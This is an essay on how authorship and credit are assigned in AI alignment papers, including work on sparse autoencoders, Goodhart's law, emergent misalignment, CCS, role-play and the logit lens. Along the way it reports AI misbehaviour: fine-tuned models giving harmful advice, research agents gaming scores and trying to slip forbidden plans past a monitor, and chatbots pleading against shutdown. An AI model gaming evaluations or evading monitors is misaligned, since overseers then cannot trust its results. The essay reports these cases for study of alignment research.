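The idea of applying this method came from a forum report by Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, which Cunningham and colleagues say "motivated this work". Their paper also cites the three for showing by experiment that the method can recover the true features behind a set of data, and lists them among the few who had already learned such dictionaries from a trained model.

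Sharkey, who had also thought of using CoinRun to demonstrate goal misgeneralization, became the last author of the new paper. Braun and Millidge are neither authors nor among the people thanked by name. The paper cites them, but the text shortens the citation to "Sharkey et al."

Something similar happened with Orseau, McGill and Legg, of whom only Orseau joined the goal misgeneralization team and became an author. Leaving Braun and Millidge off the author list is consistent with ICMJE's rule, since the idea was public and they would have had to take part in the paper to qualify. Still, if the report motivated the whole project, it would have been easy to add a line thanking all three of its authors.

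What Sharkey did after joining is less clear. Last place suggests supervision, but the main paper doesn't describe individual roles. The first three names on the preprint, Hoagy Cunningham, Aidan Ewart and Logan Riggs, share an equal-contribution mark. When the team announced the paper on LessWrong, it directed questions to these three according to the part of the research:

- Cunningham for the automatic scoring of features and the results on one kind of internal layer
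- Ewart for the experiment that used features to change how the model completed sentences about who gave what to whom
- Riggs for the studies of individual features and of how they cause one another to activate

The announcement also referred to three main researchers, so the equal-contribution mark on the preprint seems well supported. Robert Huben is fourth in the author list, without a mark, and the announcement assigned no section to him or Sharkey.

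#### Why does the conference paper begin with Huben?

The order changed when the paper appeared at ICLR:

| Version | Names, in order |
|---|---|
| Preprint, 2023 | Hoagy Cunningham\*, Aidan Ewart\*, Logan Riggs\*, Robert Huben, Lee Sharkey |
| ICLR proceedings, 2024 | Robert Huben, Hoagy Cunningham, Logan Smith, Aidan Ewart, Lee Sharkey |

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) has the same title and the same five authors as the earlier version, but lists them in a new order. Logan Riggs and Logan Smith are the same person, Logan Riggs Smith. The ICLR proceedings page gives no reason for the new order and shows no equal-contribution marks.

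Huben may have done much of the work of getting the paper through review, in which case the ICLR order is a correction. Or the team may have given a different person first place in each version, which would make sense if several people had contributed about equally. Both explanations are guesses, but if the second is right, neither order reliably ranks the contributors.

The paper now has two short names. Citations of the preprint read "Cunningham et al., 2023", while the citation on the ML Anthology, an index of machine learning papers, reads "Huben et al." with the year 2024. A reader who sees both could easily think that two teams had made the same discovery. Ewart and Riggs Smith carried the same mark as Cunningham, but both short citations leave them out because they print only the first author's name, which defeats the purpose of the mark.

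Sharkey stayed last in both versions of this paper, while three of his four co-authors changed places. On the goal misgeneralization paper, he had moved from last to third when the team added an equal-contribution mark for him. His unchanged place here suggests that the team put him last deliberately to signal seniority, not by default.

### Goodhart's law: the originator behind the writer

The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people rely on it for control. A school that judges teachers by test scores, for example, may get higher scores without better-educated pupils. The problem matters for AI alignment because designers usually train a system on a measurable proxy for what they want, and a more powerful system optimizes that proxy more strongly.

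On 30 December 2017, Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI alignment non-profit, published a post called "Goodhart Taxonomy" that proposed at least four ways a proxy can fail. About three months later, the taxonomy became the basis of *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), which lists Garrabrant second.

Garrabrant announced the paper in MIRI's *New paper* (2018) and restated the four types there, with height as a proxy for skill at basketball:

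- **Regressional:** height helps, but someone who picks players by height alone also picks up everything else that makes people tall. A random seven-footer probably isn't as good as the best player, who may be shorter.
- **Extremal:** the relationship may break down at the extremes. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk.
- **Causal:** someone who notices that basketball players are tall and takes up basketball to grow will be disappointed.
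- **Adversarial:** if teams select for height, hopeful players may lie about theirs.

#### What the paper added

Some of the paper comes almost unchanged from Garrabrant. Its definition of the regressional type matches the one in the announcement word for word, and its definition of the extremal type differs by one word. The paper also keeps Garrabrant's simple model of the regressional type, in which the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so the highest proxy scores partly reflect lucky noise. It makes the noise normally distributed.

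But most of its ten pages go further than the taxonomy. Manheim and Garrabrant begin with a common set-up for the types. A "regulator" wants to maximise a goal G but can see only a metric M, so it permits only states of the world where M is above some threshold. They then divide three of the four types into narrower ones.

| Type | Garrabrant's version | What the paper added |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting on the proxy also selects noise | Little beyond a more formal model |
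| Extremal | Extreme cases may not follow the usual relationship | Separates a rule that was too simple from a real change in the relationship |
| Causal | Changing the proxy may leave the goal unchanged | Three kinds of intervention, with diagrams, and three mistakes that look causal but belong under other types |
| Adversarial | Other agents exploit the choice of proxy | Separates agents who pursue their own goals from agents who respond to the regulator's incentives, with two types of each |

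The extremal type shows why these distinctions are useful. An engineer might predict wind damage from a gauge that reads too low in very strong winds, or might fit a straight line to a curved relationship. Both predictions fail in a storm. More data from ordinary days might eventually reveal the curve, but it would not show how the gauge behaves beyond its limits.

The paper's causal examples are about the regulator's own actions. A builder may use an accurate model of the wind to choose a site for windmills, then put up so many that they slow the wind and make the model wrong. Garrabrant's version concerned correlations that were never causal in the direction someone hoped, so the paper broadens the idea rather than just describing it in more detail.

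The largest addition is to the adversarial type. In one model, the regulator's metric is the regulator's goal plus some other quantity X:

M_R = G_R + X

An agent who knows this can select in advance for a metric of their own:

M_A = G_A × X

The agent favours cases that have a high X and also serve its own goal, G_A, well. When the regulator later picks the cases with the highest M_R, many of them have a high X, and the agent has arranged for those to suit its goal. The regulator has offered no reward, and the agent hasn't falsified anything.

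When the regulator offers a reward, the result may be what the paper calls a cobra effect. The name comes from a possibly untrue story that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people bred them to collect the money. The paper distinguishes agents who change the causes of the metric, as the breeders did, from agents whose efforts only put more selection pressure on it and so cause the regressional or extremal type.

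#### Who wrote it up, and who extended it?

David Manheim is listed before Garrabrant on the paper. Alphabetical order would put Garrabrant first, so the two of them must have chosen this order, which suggests that Manheim was more than an assistant. Garrabrant made Manheim's role sound smaller in the announcement, writing that he had "helped write up my taxonomy as a paper going into more detail". Manheim has since said that he wrote the paper with Garrabrant and that it extended the ideas in Garrabrant's post.

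Both accounts credit Garrabrant with the four original types, as the paper does explicitly in its opening pages. Neither account identifies who devised the subcategories and models, and the paper has no contribution statement and uses "we" throughout. Manheim probably did most of that work, given the author order and Manheim's later paper on failures among several agents, the subject to which this paper had added most. But Garrabrant may have contributed to the new material in conversation or by editing drafts.

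If Manheim wrote and extended most of the paper, he deserved first place, and "helped write up" understates his work. Second place also seems right for Garrabrant, whose four types still organise the whole paper. Neither lost much from the order, because short citations of two-author papers usually include both names. Readers can also see where the taxonomy came from, because the second paragraph says that the paper "expands on an earlier discussion by Garrabrant".

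### What decided the order?

| Paper | Originator's place | The originator's other documented work | Who else did much of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Activation Addition* | Turner, first | Led the team, wrote core code, designed experiments | MacDiarmid, last |
| *Sparse Autoencoders* | Sharkey, last | Co-wrote the forum report; role on the paper not stated | Cunningham, Ewart and Riggs Smith, the first three on the preprint and second to fourth at ICLR |
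| *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* | Garrabrant, second of two | Wrote the original post; share of the paper not stated | Manheim, first |

The three originators ended up in different positions in the author list, so having the idea didn't decide their position. It didn't guarantee authorship either. Braun and Millidge had shared the idea behind the sparse autoencoder paper with Sharkey, but only Sharkey joined the project. Joining seems to decide whether an originator becomes an author, and the work they do afterward seems to decide their position.

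Leading the team is a better predictor of position, though a leader may come first or last. Turner, who led *Activation Addition* and also did technical work, is listed first, while Sharkey, who probably supervised the sparse autoencoder project, is listed last. An originator who does neither can expect to be listed after whoever produces the paper, as Garrabrant apparently was.

The people who ran the experiments or wrote the text usually came first, as is the convention. Manheim did, and so did the three equal contributors on the sparse autoencoder preprint. The clear exception is MacDiarmid, the experimentalist, who lost out in the author order while the originator did not. Leech, who did most of the writing on the same paper, came fourth and then third.

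Three papers can't show what is typical, especially since the originator joined in all three. But none of these originators has much reason to complain about their place. Turner's name comes first in every citation, and Garrabrant's appears beside Manheim's. Short citations leave out Sharkey's name, but his last place is valuable in machine learning because readers take it as a sign of seniority, and the forum report still circulates under his name. The people with more reason to complain are MacDiarmid, who did most of the programming but is listed last, and Ewart and Riggs Smith, whose equal share of the work never shows in a short citation.

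## What do professors and mentors supply, and what credit do they receive?

Readers usually assume that the last author listed on a machine learning paper supervised the work, but supervising can mean posing the question, meeting the team every week, rewriting the draft, finding computing power or lending a respected name. David Krueger joined the goal misgeneralization project late and was listed last on its paper for his ideas and writing.

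ICMJE's rules and the CRediT roles cover most of these jobs, but neither has a category for academic standing. A well-known professor may help an unknown team most by getting busy people to open the paper, and contribution statements are unlikely to mention that.

### Emergent misalignment: the people who noticed it

Fine-tuning a language model means training it further on new examples. In *Emergent Misalignment* (ICML 2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues reported what happened when they fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user. Betley, Warncke and colleagues reviewed that experiment and added new ones in a follow-up, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, published in Nature in January 2026.

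The team trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks, each answered with uncommented code that had a security flaw. They expected it to learn only this habit, and it did write insecure code on new tasks more than 80% of the time. But it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. When a user complained of boredom, it suggested looking through the medicine cabinet for expired pills. On a set of selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1.

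The team also trained two comparison models. One was trained on secure code, and the other on the same insecure code but with examples in which the user had asked for the flaws, say for a security class. Neither went wrong in the same way, so the team suspects that the apparent intent behind the code matters more than the code itself.

For the Nature paper, the team tried a training set without any code. They told a model to be evil, had it continue lists of numbers, and deleted the instruction. The resulting lists often included numbers such as 666 and 911. GPT-4o became misaligned after training on these too, most strongly when the test questions had the same format as the training examples. The team also found the effect in a base model, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions or behave well, so the effect can't be due solely to that training.

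#### Who made the finding, and where are their names?

Here the idea came out of the experiments, whereas in the earlier cases someone had the idea before it was tested. In the Nature paper's contribution statement, the team wrote that Jan Betley and Anna Sztyber-Betley "made the initial finding". Both also built datasets, trained models, ran tests and did much of the writing.

The order of names changed between the two papers. In the table, "experiments" covers making the datasets, training the models, and developing and running the evaluations. Asterisks mark the people listed as equal contributors in Nature. Everyone except Megha Srivastava also took part in discussions and gave input on all parts of the project.

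| Author | Place in 2025 | Place in Nature | Contribution recorded in Nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Betley | 1 | 1\* | Initial finding, experiments, writing |
| Daniel Tan | 2 | 4 | Experiments |
| Niels Warncke | 3 | 2\* | Experiments, writing |
| Anna Sztyber-Betley | 4 | 3\* | Initial finding, experiments, writing |
| Xuchan Bao | 5 | 5 | Experiments |
| Martín Soto | 6 | 6 | Discussions and input |
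| Megha Srivastava | – | 7 | Writing |
| Nathan Labenz | 7 | 8 | Discussions and input |
| Owain Evans | 8 | 9 | Supervision |

Sztyber-Betley was fourth of eight on the first paper, behind two people whom the team doesn't credit with the finding. The Nature version partly corrects this by listing her third and giving her the mark. But the mark went to the three people who both ran experiments and did most of the writing, and one of them, Warncke, didn't make the discovery. On this paper, as on most of the earlier ones, the author order depended on the work people did, and the two originators received prominent credit because they had also done that work.

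Tan moved the other way, from second on the first paper, which introduced the finding, to fourth on the Nature paper. He worked on the project as a fellow of MATS, a programme that places newcomers to alignment research with experienced mentors. The simplest explanation for the move is that the Nature paper contains many new experiments and a new text, and others did more of both. Tan isn't among the main writers. The contribution statement doesn't separate the old experiments from the new, so it isn't evidence that second place was too high in 2025.

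#### What Evans supplied

Evans, who works at the non-profit Truthful AI and at UC Berkeley, is listed last on both papers. The contribution statement lists him as the supervisor and as one of eight people who gave input throughout the project, but not among those who made the finding, ran the experiments or did most of the writing. Under ICMJE's rules, general supervision alone would not make him an author, but his input probably would if it shaped the design and he also reviewed the text.

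Open Philanthropy funded Betley and Evans, OpenAI gave computing credits, and Constellation, a research centre, hosted the team. Evans's reputation may have helped to attract this support, but the paper doesn't record who applied for it.

Last place therefore seems right for Evans as long as readers take it to mean supervision. They would give him too much credit if they assumed that the senior author had the idea and the others carried it out. The first sentence of the contribution statement rules out that assumption, which is a good reason for papers to include such statements.

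#### How much was the discovery worth?

The referees disagreed about what was valuable in the paper, which affects who deserves most of the credit. Nature published their reports in a *Peer Review File*. One referee found the jump from insecure code to hostility toward humans very surprising and recommended acceptance. Another still had substantial reservations after a revision. This referee argued that earlier research had found a single direction in a model's activations that governs whether it refuses harmful requests, so it was no great surprise that narrow training could undo refusal in general. The referee considered what remained a "surprise discovery" without enough theory, mechanism or defences.

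If the second referee is right that the paper is valuable because its finding is surprising, nearly all of that value came from the two people who noticed the effect, and Sztyber-Betley's fourth place in the 2025 author list looks too low. But the first referee also praised the comparison with a model that stayed well behaved when the users in its training data had asked for the insecure code. That result turned an odd observation into evidence about what the model had learned. The contribution statement names five people who worked on the experiments but doesn't say who thought of this comparison, so nobody outside the team can tell how much credit for it belongs to the two people who noticed the effect.

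### Discovering latent knowledge: a student first and two professors last

A language model may write something false even when its activations contain the right answer, for instance because it is imitating a common misconception. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) looked for a way to read the answer from the activations without labels showing which answers were correct.

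They took a yes-no question, such as whether cats are mammals, and wrote it out once with the answer "Yes" and once with the answer "No". They then trained a probe, a very small classifier, to turn the model's activations for each version into a probability that the version is true. The probe could easily have detected which answer each version ended with, so the team subtracted the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from those of each "Yes" version, and did the same for "No".

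The probe learns by reducing two penalties, averaged over all the questions:

consistency penalty = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence penalty = [the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻]²

p⁺ is the probability that the "Yes" version is true, and p⁻ is the probability that the "No" version is true. A statement and its negation can't both be true, so the first penalty pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1. The second penalty pushes one of them toward zero, which stops the probe from satisfying the first by answering 0.5 to everything. The team called the method Contrast-Consistent Search, or CCS.

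Across ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. Asking the models directly, with a correction for their bias toward one answer, gave 67.2%, and a classifier trained on the correct labels reached 83.7%. The CCS figure is somewhat inflated because the probe doesn't identify which of its two groups is the true one, and the team scored it with whichever labelling fitted better.

The team also put wrongly answered questions before the real one. In the one model this strongly affected, ordinary accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. CCS thus seemed to find the truth despite the misleading output. The unfamiliar format, rather than the falsehoods, may have confused the model, because the team reported in a footnote that correctly answered questions had a similar effect.

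#### Whose question was it?

Collin Burns, then a doctoral student at UC Berkeley, and Haotian Ye of Peking University are listed first, with an equal-contribution mark. Dan Klein and Jacob Steinhardt, the Berkeley professors with whom Burns worked, come last. This is the standard order, and the ICLR version kept it. The main paper has no contribution statement, so readers can't tell from the order whether the question came from a student or a professor, which professor supervised the work from day to day, or how much either professor wrote.

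Some indirect evidence suggests that the question was Burns's. Burns also published a forum post for alignment researchers about how the method might one day reveal what a model more capable than any human believes. The post presents the results as the team's but the hypotheses and the wider plan as Burns's own. This fits a student who arrived with a research direction, though students also adopt an adviser's question and come to think of it as theirs.

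Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu had already posed the problem of "eliciting latent knowledge", or how to get a model to reveal what it knows when people can't check the answer. Burns and colleagues wrote that their own problem was similar, but that they tested it on existing models while the earlier team studied the worst case in theory. They cited the earlier report and thanked Christiano and Beth Barnes for discussions about the work's long-term impact. That seems enough credit for people who had stated a general problem. Nothing in the paper suggests that they proposed the probe or the two penalties.

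The team thanked Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, for "helpful experiment suggestions and resources early on in the project". Senior authors often supply suggestions and resources too, but Kaplan received an acknowledgment while Klein and Steinhardt received authorship. The difference may be fair, since Kaplan's suggestions could have come in one conversation and the professors presumably worked with Burns throughout. The paper doesn't confirm this, because it describes Kaplan's help in one line and never describes the professors' help. Readers also can't assume that the professors paid for everything, since Burns had a fellowship from Open Philanthropy.

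#### Who answers for the method later?

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* directly criticizes CCS. It proves that arbitrary features of a model's activations, not only knowledge, can satisfy the consistency that CCS looks for. In its experiments, the method sometimes picked out a different, more prominent feature. The paper cites CCS as "Burns et al., 2023", as do papers that use or praise the method. The first author is therefore named in both the praise and the criticism, while the professors are left out, as is Ye, despite the equal-contribution mark.

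This reflects well on the professors. Either the author order is accurate, or they supplied the question as well as the supervision and still gave a student the most visible place.

Burns later appeared much less prominently in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, by Wen, Ankner and colleagues. Burns is ninth of thirteen authors, and Jan Leike is last. The paper introduced another way to draw out a model's abilities without human labels, which did about as well as training on human labels in tests of common misconceptions, mathematics and judging the helpfulness of answers. It continues a line of research that Burns had argued for and helped to open, but readers can learn almost nothing from ninth place about what Burns did for this paper. It could have been a decisive suggestion, some useful comments or a few weeks of programming.

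### Role-play: the professor in first place

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) proposed a way of talking about chatbots that avoids treating them as people. The first author is Murray Shanahan, a professor at Imperial College London who also worked at DeepMind, followed by Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, both of the open research group EleutherAI. The paper appeared as a preprint in May 2023 and in *Nature* that November.

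The paper is an argument, with no experiments in the usual sense, so it has no experimentalist. Its three authors offer two metaphors. In the simpler one, a chatbot plays a character, much as an actor does. If it pleads not to be switched off, it is playing an AI under threat, a science fiction character that appears many times in its training data.

In the second metaphor, the model is a simulator that holds many possible characters open at once and narrows them down as the conversation goes on. The game of twenty questions illustrates this. A person playing it picks an object at the start, whereas a chatbot gives answers consistent with its earlier ones without ever choosing an object. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it may name a different object that fits all the answers equally well.

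#### Where the second metaphor came from

The simulator idea came from "Simulators", a September 2022 LessWrong post by someone who writes as Janus. In *Large Language Models*, an overview of his work, Shanahan says that the role-play view "draws heavily on" this post. The preprint cites the post in its introduction, for the idea of many characters in superposition, and again when describing the model as a simulator.

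Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds had each published earlier work that went into the role-play paper's argument. The paper cites Reynolds and McDonell's *Multiversal Views on Language Models* (2021) for the picture of a conversation as a tree of branching worlds. Shanahan had warned in an earlier paper against describing language models in human terms, and the role-play paper offers a remedy for that problem. The simulator idea, however, came from the forum.

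The author order doesn't show how they divided the work, and the preprint has no contribution statement. Shanahan may be listed first because he wrote most of the text, which would follow the usual custom and is quite likely for a philosophical paper that continues his own earlier one. He may also be first because an established name would help the paper with editors and readers. Both could be true, and if he wrote most of the text, he would deserve first place even if his name was also a reason.

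The paper does more than restate a metaphor. It applies role-play to false statements, for example, and separates three cases that look alike from outside. A chatbot may be making something up, or it may be playing an honest character whose information is out of date, or it may be playing a liar. The authors suggest ways to tell these apart:

- If the chatbot is making things up, its answers will vary a lot when the user generates them repeatedly.
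- If it has learned something false, it will keep giving nearly the same answer.
- If it is playing a liar, the lie has to change with the listener. A dishonest car dealer deceives one buyer about the age of a car and another about its mileage, so a tester who plays both buyers can catch the dealer out.

#### Did Janus get enough credit?

janus, who wrote "Simulators", later played it down, commenting in *All of janus's Comments + Replies* that the post "mostly says obvious and uncontroversial things" but had helped by pointing them out. If so, its main contribution was a vocabulary, which is usually credited with a citation. But originators can be too modest, and Shanahan's own description is better evidence because he had no reason to exaggerate his debt to an anonymous blogger.

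By that description, the preprint gives Janus somewhat less credit than was due. A reader sees two ordinary citations among many and can't tell that the whole approach draws on one of these sources. The acknowledgments thank five people but not Janus. A sentence like the one in Shanahan's overview would have been enough.

Janus is a pseudonym. Neither the preprint nor Shanahan's overview identifies the person behind it, so readers can't tell from them whether the originator had any other part in the paper. A hiring committee also can't count a citation of Janus in anyone's favour unless that person comes forward. A professor's standing has an unusually large effect on an idea like this because it can help get the idea from a forum into Nature, while the credit for publishing there goes to the people who signed the article.

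### Who gets the credit when AI agents run the experiments?

By 2026, AI agents had taken over the human experimentalist's traditional role in some alignment papers. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 both proposed and tested methods for correcting ten known faults in small language models, including deception, flattery of the user and obedience to disguised harmful requests.

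Five agents worked on each fault in parallel, starting from a survey of the literature that other agents had compiled. An agent would choose a method and write it up as a short paper before seeing any result. Once a monitoring program had approved the code, the agent trained the model for about half an hour on a single processor. A separate program then scored the trained model on several benchmarks. For each benchmark the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method had achieved:

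share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which falls to zero if a method leaves even one benchmark unimproved. They worked for up to 48 hours, posting their results to a shared forum and leaderboard and reading one another's. For all ten faults, the top method also beat the untreated model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

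#### What was left for people to do

Chen and colleagues chose the faults, selected and checked the benchmarks, wrote the rules and built the system that enforced them. They also checked the agents for cheating and confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent had resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance, and in some it had tried to get a forbidden plan through review. An agent can't answer for a result afterward, so a person had to check, and under ICMJE's fourth criterion that person has to be an author.

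These are mostly a supervisor's tasks, yet the people who did them fill the whole author list, including first place, where the field expects the person who ran the experiments. Chen Yueh-Han, a member of the Anthropic Fellows Program, is first and Jan Hendrik Kirchner of Anthropic is last, which looks like the usual order for a fellow and a mentor. The main paper has no contribution statement, so readers can't tell from the order which of the three conceived the project, who built the system or who supervised whom.

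The study also involved 28 experienced human researchers, who contributed 30 ideas for fixing seven of the faults. Each was paid $150 an hour for up to eight hours. When the team implemented these ideas, the best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison favours the agents, as the team points out. The researchers had one attempt and no chance to revise, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored methods and so includes some luck.

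The 28 are not authors. In the acknowledgments, the team thanks ten people for feedback and conversations but doesn't mention the 28 as a group. This seems defensible, because the team paid them and used their ideas mainly for comparison, so they were closer to study participants than to collaborators. It would be less defensible if one of their ideas had become the paper's leading method.

#### Do the agents still need someone else's idea?

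Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well. The team concluded that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers on problems of this kind.

By contrast, *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that people who direct research agents still play a pivotal role, above all in coming up with ideas. The two findings can be reconciled because they concern different tasks. *Aligning Autoresearch* concerned the creation of benchmarks, which requires someone to decide what is worth measuring, while Chen's agents started with existing benchmarks and only had to raise the scores. Human ideas may matter a great deal in choosing what to measure but little once the benchmark is fixed. Chen and colleagues limit their results to faults that a benchmark can measure, and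 they propose a similar division of labour, in which people choose or build the tests, agents search for methods and people refine what the agents find.

The agents' ideas also had human sources. For flattery, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, an approach that built on an earlier paper by human researchers. When the team removed the literature survey from one run on flattery, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap instead of 29.4%. The comparison used only one run with the survey and one without, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but it suggests that an agent's idea is often a variation on something published. Researchers who developed the published methods can expect a citation at best, as they would from a human team. The agents had to cite at least five references in every short paper.

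#### How contribution statements treat the agents

Two other papers from 2026 include statements that show who gets the credit, though both are about automated research in general, not alignment. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) studies papers that agents produced. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan conceived the project. Peter Kirgis and Andrew Schwartz built the agents and led the analysis of their logs, and Kirgis and Kapoor drafted the paper. Kirgis, who is named first, therefore did programming, analysis and writing, as a first author would have done before there were agents. The researchers who did the original work reviewed what the agents had written, and the statement credits them for it.

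That statement does not list the agents. The team mentions AI in a separate disclosure, alongside tasks such as copyediting, help with code and formatting, and says that people verified the output. The team also credits Cozmin Ududec and Magda Dubois, collaborators outside the core group, with contributing to the concept.

*The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and Yamada, 2026) describes a system that carries out research and writes it up. The three share first authorship, and according to the contribution statement, all of them helped start the project and contributed core ideas. Robert Tjarko Lange led the project and the writing and coded the core of the experiments, Luca Grillotti led the development of the illustration tool, and Yutaro Yamada ran the submission to a conference. Lange also "conducted the aggregated paper generation experiments", in which the system generated the papers.

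This evidence suggests that when AI agents run an experiment, the credit goes to the person who built or directed them. That is reasonable, since NeurIPS and other venues don't accept an AI agent as an author and somebody has to vouch for the results. But it makes the experimentalist's role much more like the sponsor's. A fellow who sets a problem, supplies the computing and checks the results while agents do the rest can now expect to be first author, although a professor who did the same for a student would normally expect to be last author.

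## Do acknowledgments and citations carry the credit that the author list leaves out?

Ajeya Cotra, Alexander Turner and the blogger nostalgebraist each published an idea that other people developed into a paper without them. All three papers cite the original post and mention its writer in the acknowledgments, so a careful reader can tell where the idea came from, though someone who finds the same idea in a later paper sometimes can't.

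### The logit lens and its pseudonymous author

After its last layer, a language model converts its activations into logits, which are scores for every token it could produce next. *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) introduced the "logit lens", which applies the same conversion to activations from earlier layers of GPT-2, and described the result as an observation the writer had "not seen made elsewhere".

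In the early layers, the lens often produced nonsense or words that were merely the right part of speech. By the middle of the network, it usually produced a good guess, which the later layers refined. When the text was "GPT-3, an aut", one early guess was "autoreceptor", which later became the correct "autoregressive". nostalgebraist warned that the lens reveals only some of the information in the activations.

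Two commenters, Gurkenglas and algon33, improved the post. nostalgebraist had argued that the model discards its input almost immediately, because the first layer already looked much more like the output than the input did. Gurkenglas objected that the measure behind this claim isn't a true distance. Both commenters suggested comparing each layer with the input instead, and the sudden jump turned out to be far smaller. nostalgebraist added the new plots and thanked both of them by name, but people who cite the post probably won't mention them.

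Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, turned the trick into a more reliable tool. They found that it worked badly on several newer models. On two of these, the top guess in more than half the layers was often just the token that the model had been given. Their tuned lens adds a correction for each layer:

logit lens = LayerNorm(h) × W

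tuned lens = LayerNorm(Ah + b) × W

Here h stands for the activations, LayerNorm rescales them, and W converts them into logits. The team trained the correction, A and b, to bring each layer's prediction as close as possible to the model's final one. These predictions were more accurate and less biased towards particular words. The team also used them to detect prompts containing hostile instructions, with perfect or nearly perfect results on five of nine tasks. An existing method did at least as well on eight of the nine.

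Belrose and colleagues credit nostalgebraist with the method they correct, the logit lens. They write that it "was introduced by nostalgebraist (2020)", spend a section on how it works and where it fails, and describe a variant that nostalgebraist published in 2021. They also thank nostalgebraist "for discussions leading to this paper". The citation and the thanks together seem fair, since the team added the correction, the training and nearly all the tests. But "discussions" could mean anything from encouragement to the idea for the correction, and supplying that idea would give nostalgebraist a much stronger claim to authorship.

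Later writers name nostalgebraist less consistently:

- *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) cites nostalgebraist and Belrose side by side, one for each lens.
- *LogitLens4LLMs* (2025), which adapts the method to newer models, attributes "the original Logit Lens concept" to a numbered reference, with no name in the sentence.
- Bau Lab, a research group that explains the method on a teaching site, says it came from "an anonymous blog post".

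The post isn't anonymous. A pseudonym can build up a reputation just as a legal name can, but only if people repeat it.

### Sandwiching: a design that somebody else carried out

People who train AI systems today usually check the answers themselves. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising a system that is better at the task than its supervisors. It is hard to study because researchers need both a model that outperforms people and a way to tell whether people supervised it well.

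Cotra, who later helped to pose the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, suggested a way around this on the Alignment Forum in 2021. Researchers would choose a task at which a model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts, so that its ability is "sandwiched" between theirs. The ordinary people would try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help. Experts would then judge whether the attempt had succeeded. For example, Cotra asked whether people with no medical training could get a language model to give only sound medical advice, without asking a clinician or reading the medical literature.

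Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simple version at Anthropic. They hired people to answer multiple-choice questions, some with a chatbot's help and some without. Questions from a test called MMLU required specialist knowledge. Those from another test, QuALITY, were about stories of roughly 5,000 words, and participants had five minutes per question, too little time to read the story. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

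| Who answered | Specialist questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| People with the model, combined by weighted vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts, from published estimates | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People working with the model outscored both the model alone and people alone. But the test was easier than the one Cotra had described. An answer key replaced the experts, and participants could only talk to the model, not retrain it. They also saw the correct answer after every question, which would be impossible in a real case of scalable oversight. On each task, the team excluded one of the five participants because their score without the model (84% and 89%) was far too high for a non-expert.

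#### One citation and 38 authors

In the text, Bowman and colleagues credit Cotra with the design of the experiment. They say that their technique is "based closely on the as-yet-untested *sandwiching* proposal", and they name Cotra at least seven times, including in the caption of the first figure and in the conclusion. In the acknowledgments, they thank Cotra and six other people for "feedback and discussion". They also thank all ten hired participants by name, which Chen and colleagues didn't do for the 28 researchers in their study of automated research.

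Cotra proposed the experiment but isn't among the paper's 47 authors. According to the contribution statement, Bowman led the project, wrote much of the paper and did most of the experimental work. The statement lists specific jobs for eight others, such as building the interface, managing the participants or overseeing the project. It credits the remaining 38 only with having "contributed to the development of otherwise-unpublished models or infrastructure", so helping to build the model or the systems around it was enough to be named as an author.

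Anthropic hadn't published the model, so the team had no paper to cite for it, and authorship was one way to recognise the people who built it. Cotra's proposal was already public and easy to cite. But if teams generally work this way, publishing an idea early makes it easier for others to leave its originator off the author list.

Cotra would have a good claim to authorship under the Ecological Society of America's rule but not under ICMJE's. Building the model wouldn't by itself qualify the 38 under ICMJE's rule either. The citation looks fair by the usual treatment of published ideas, but stingy by the standard the team applied to its own colleagues. The paper doesn't say whether anyone offered Cotra authorship.

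### Self-fulfilling misalignment: essays behind an experiment

Language models learn from text that includes stories and research about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. Turner worried that a model might learn from this text how an AI is expected to behave, and then behave that way. He described this worry in March 2025 in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (TurnTrout, 2025), posted under his forum name. He wanted someone to build a dataset to measure the effect in existing models and compare remedies on a small scale. If the results were promising, he wanted an AI company to try the remedies on a large scale.

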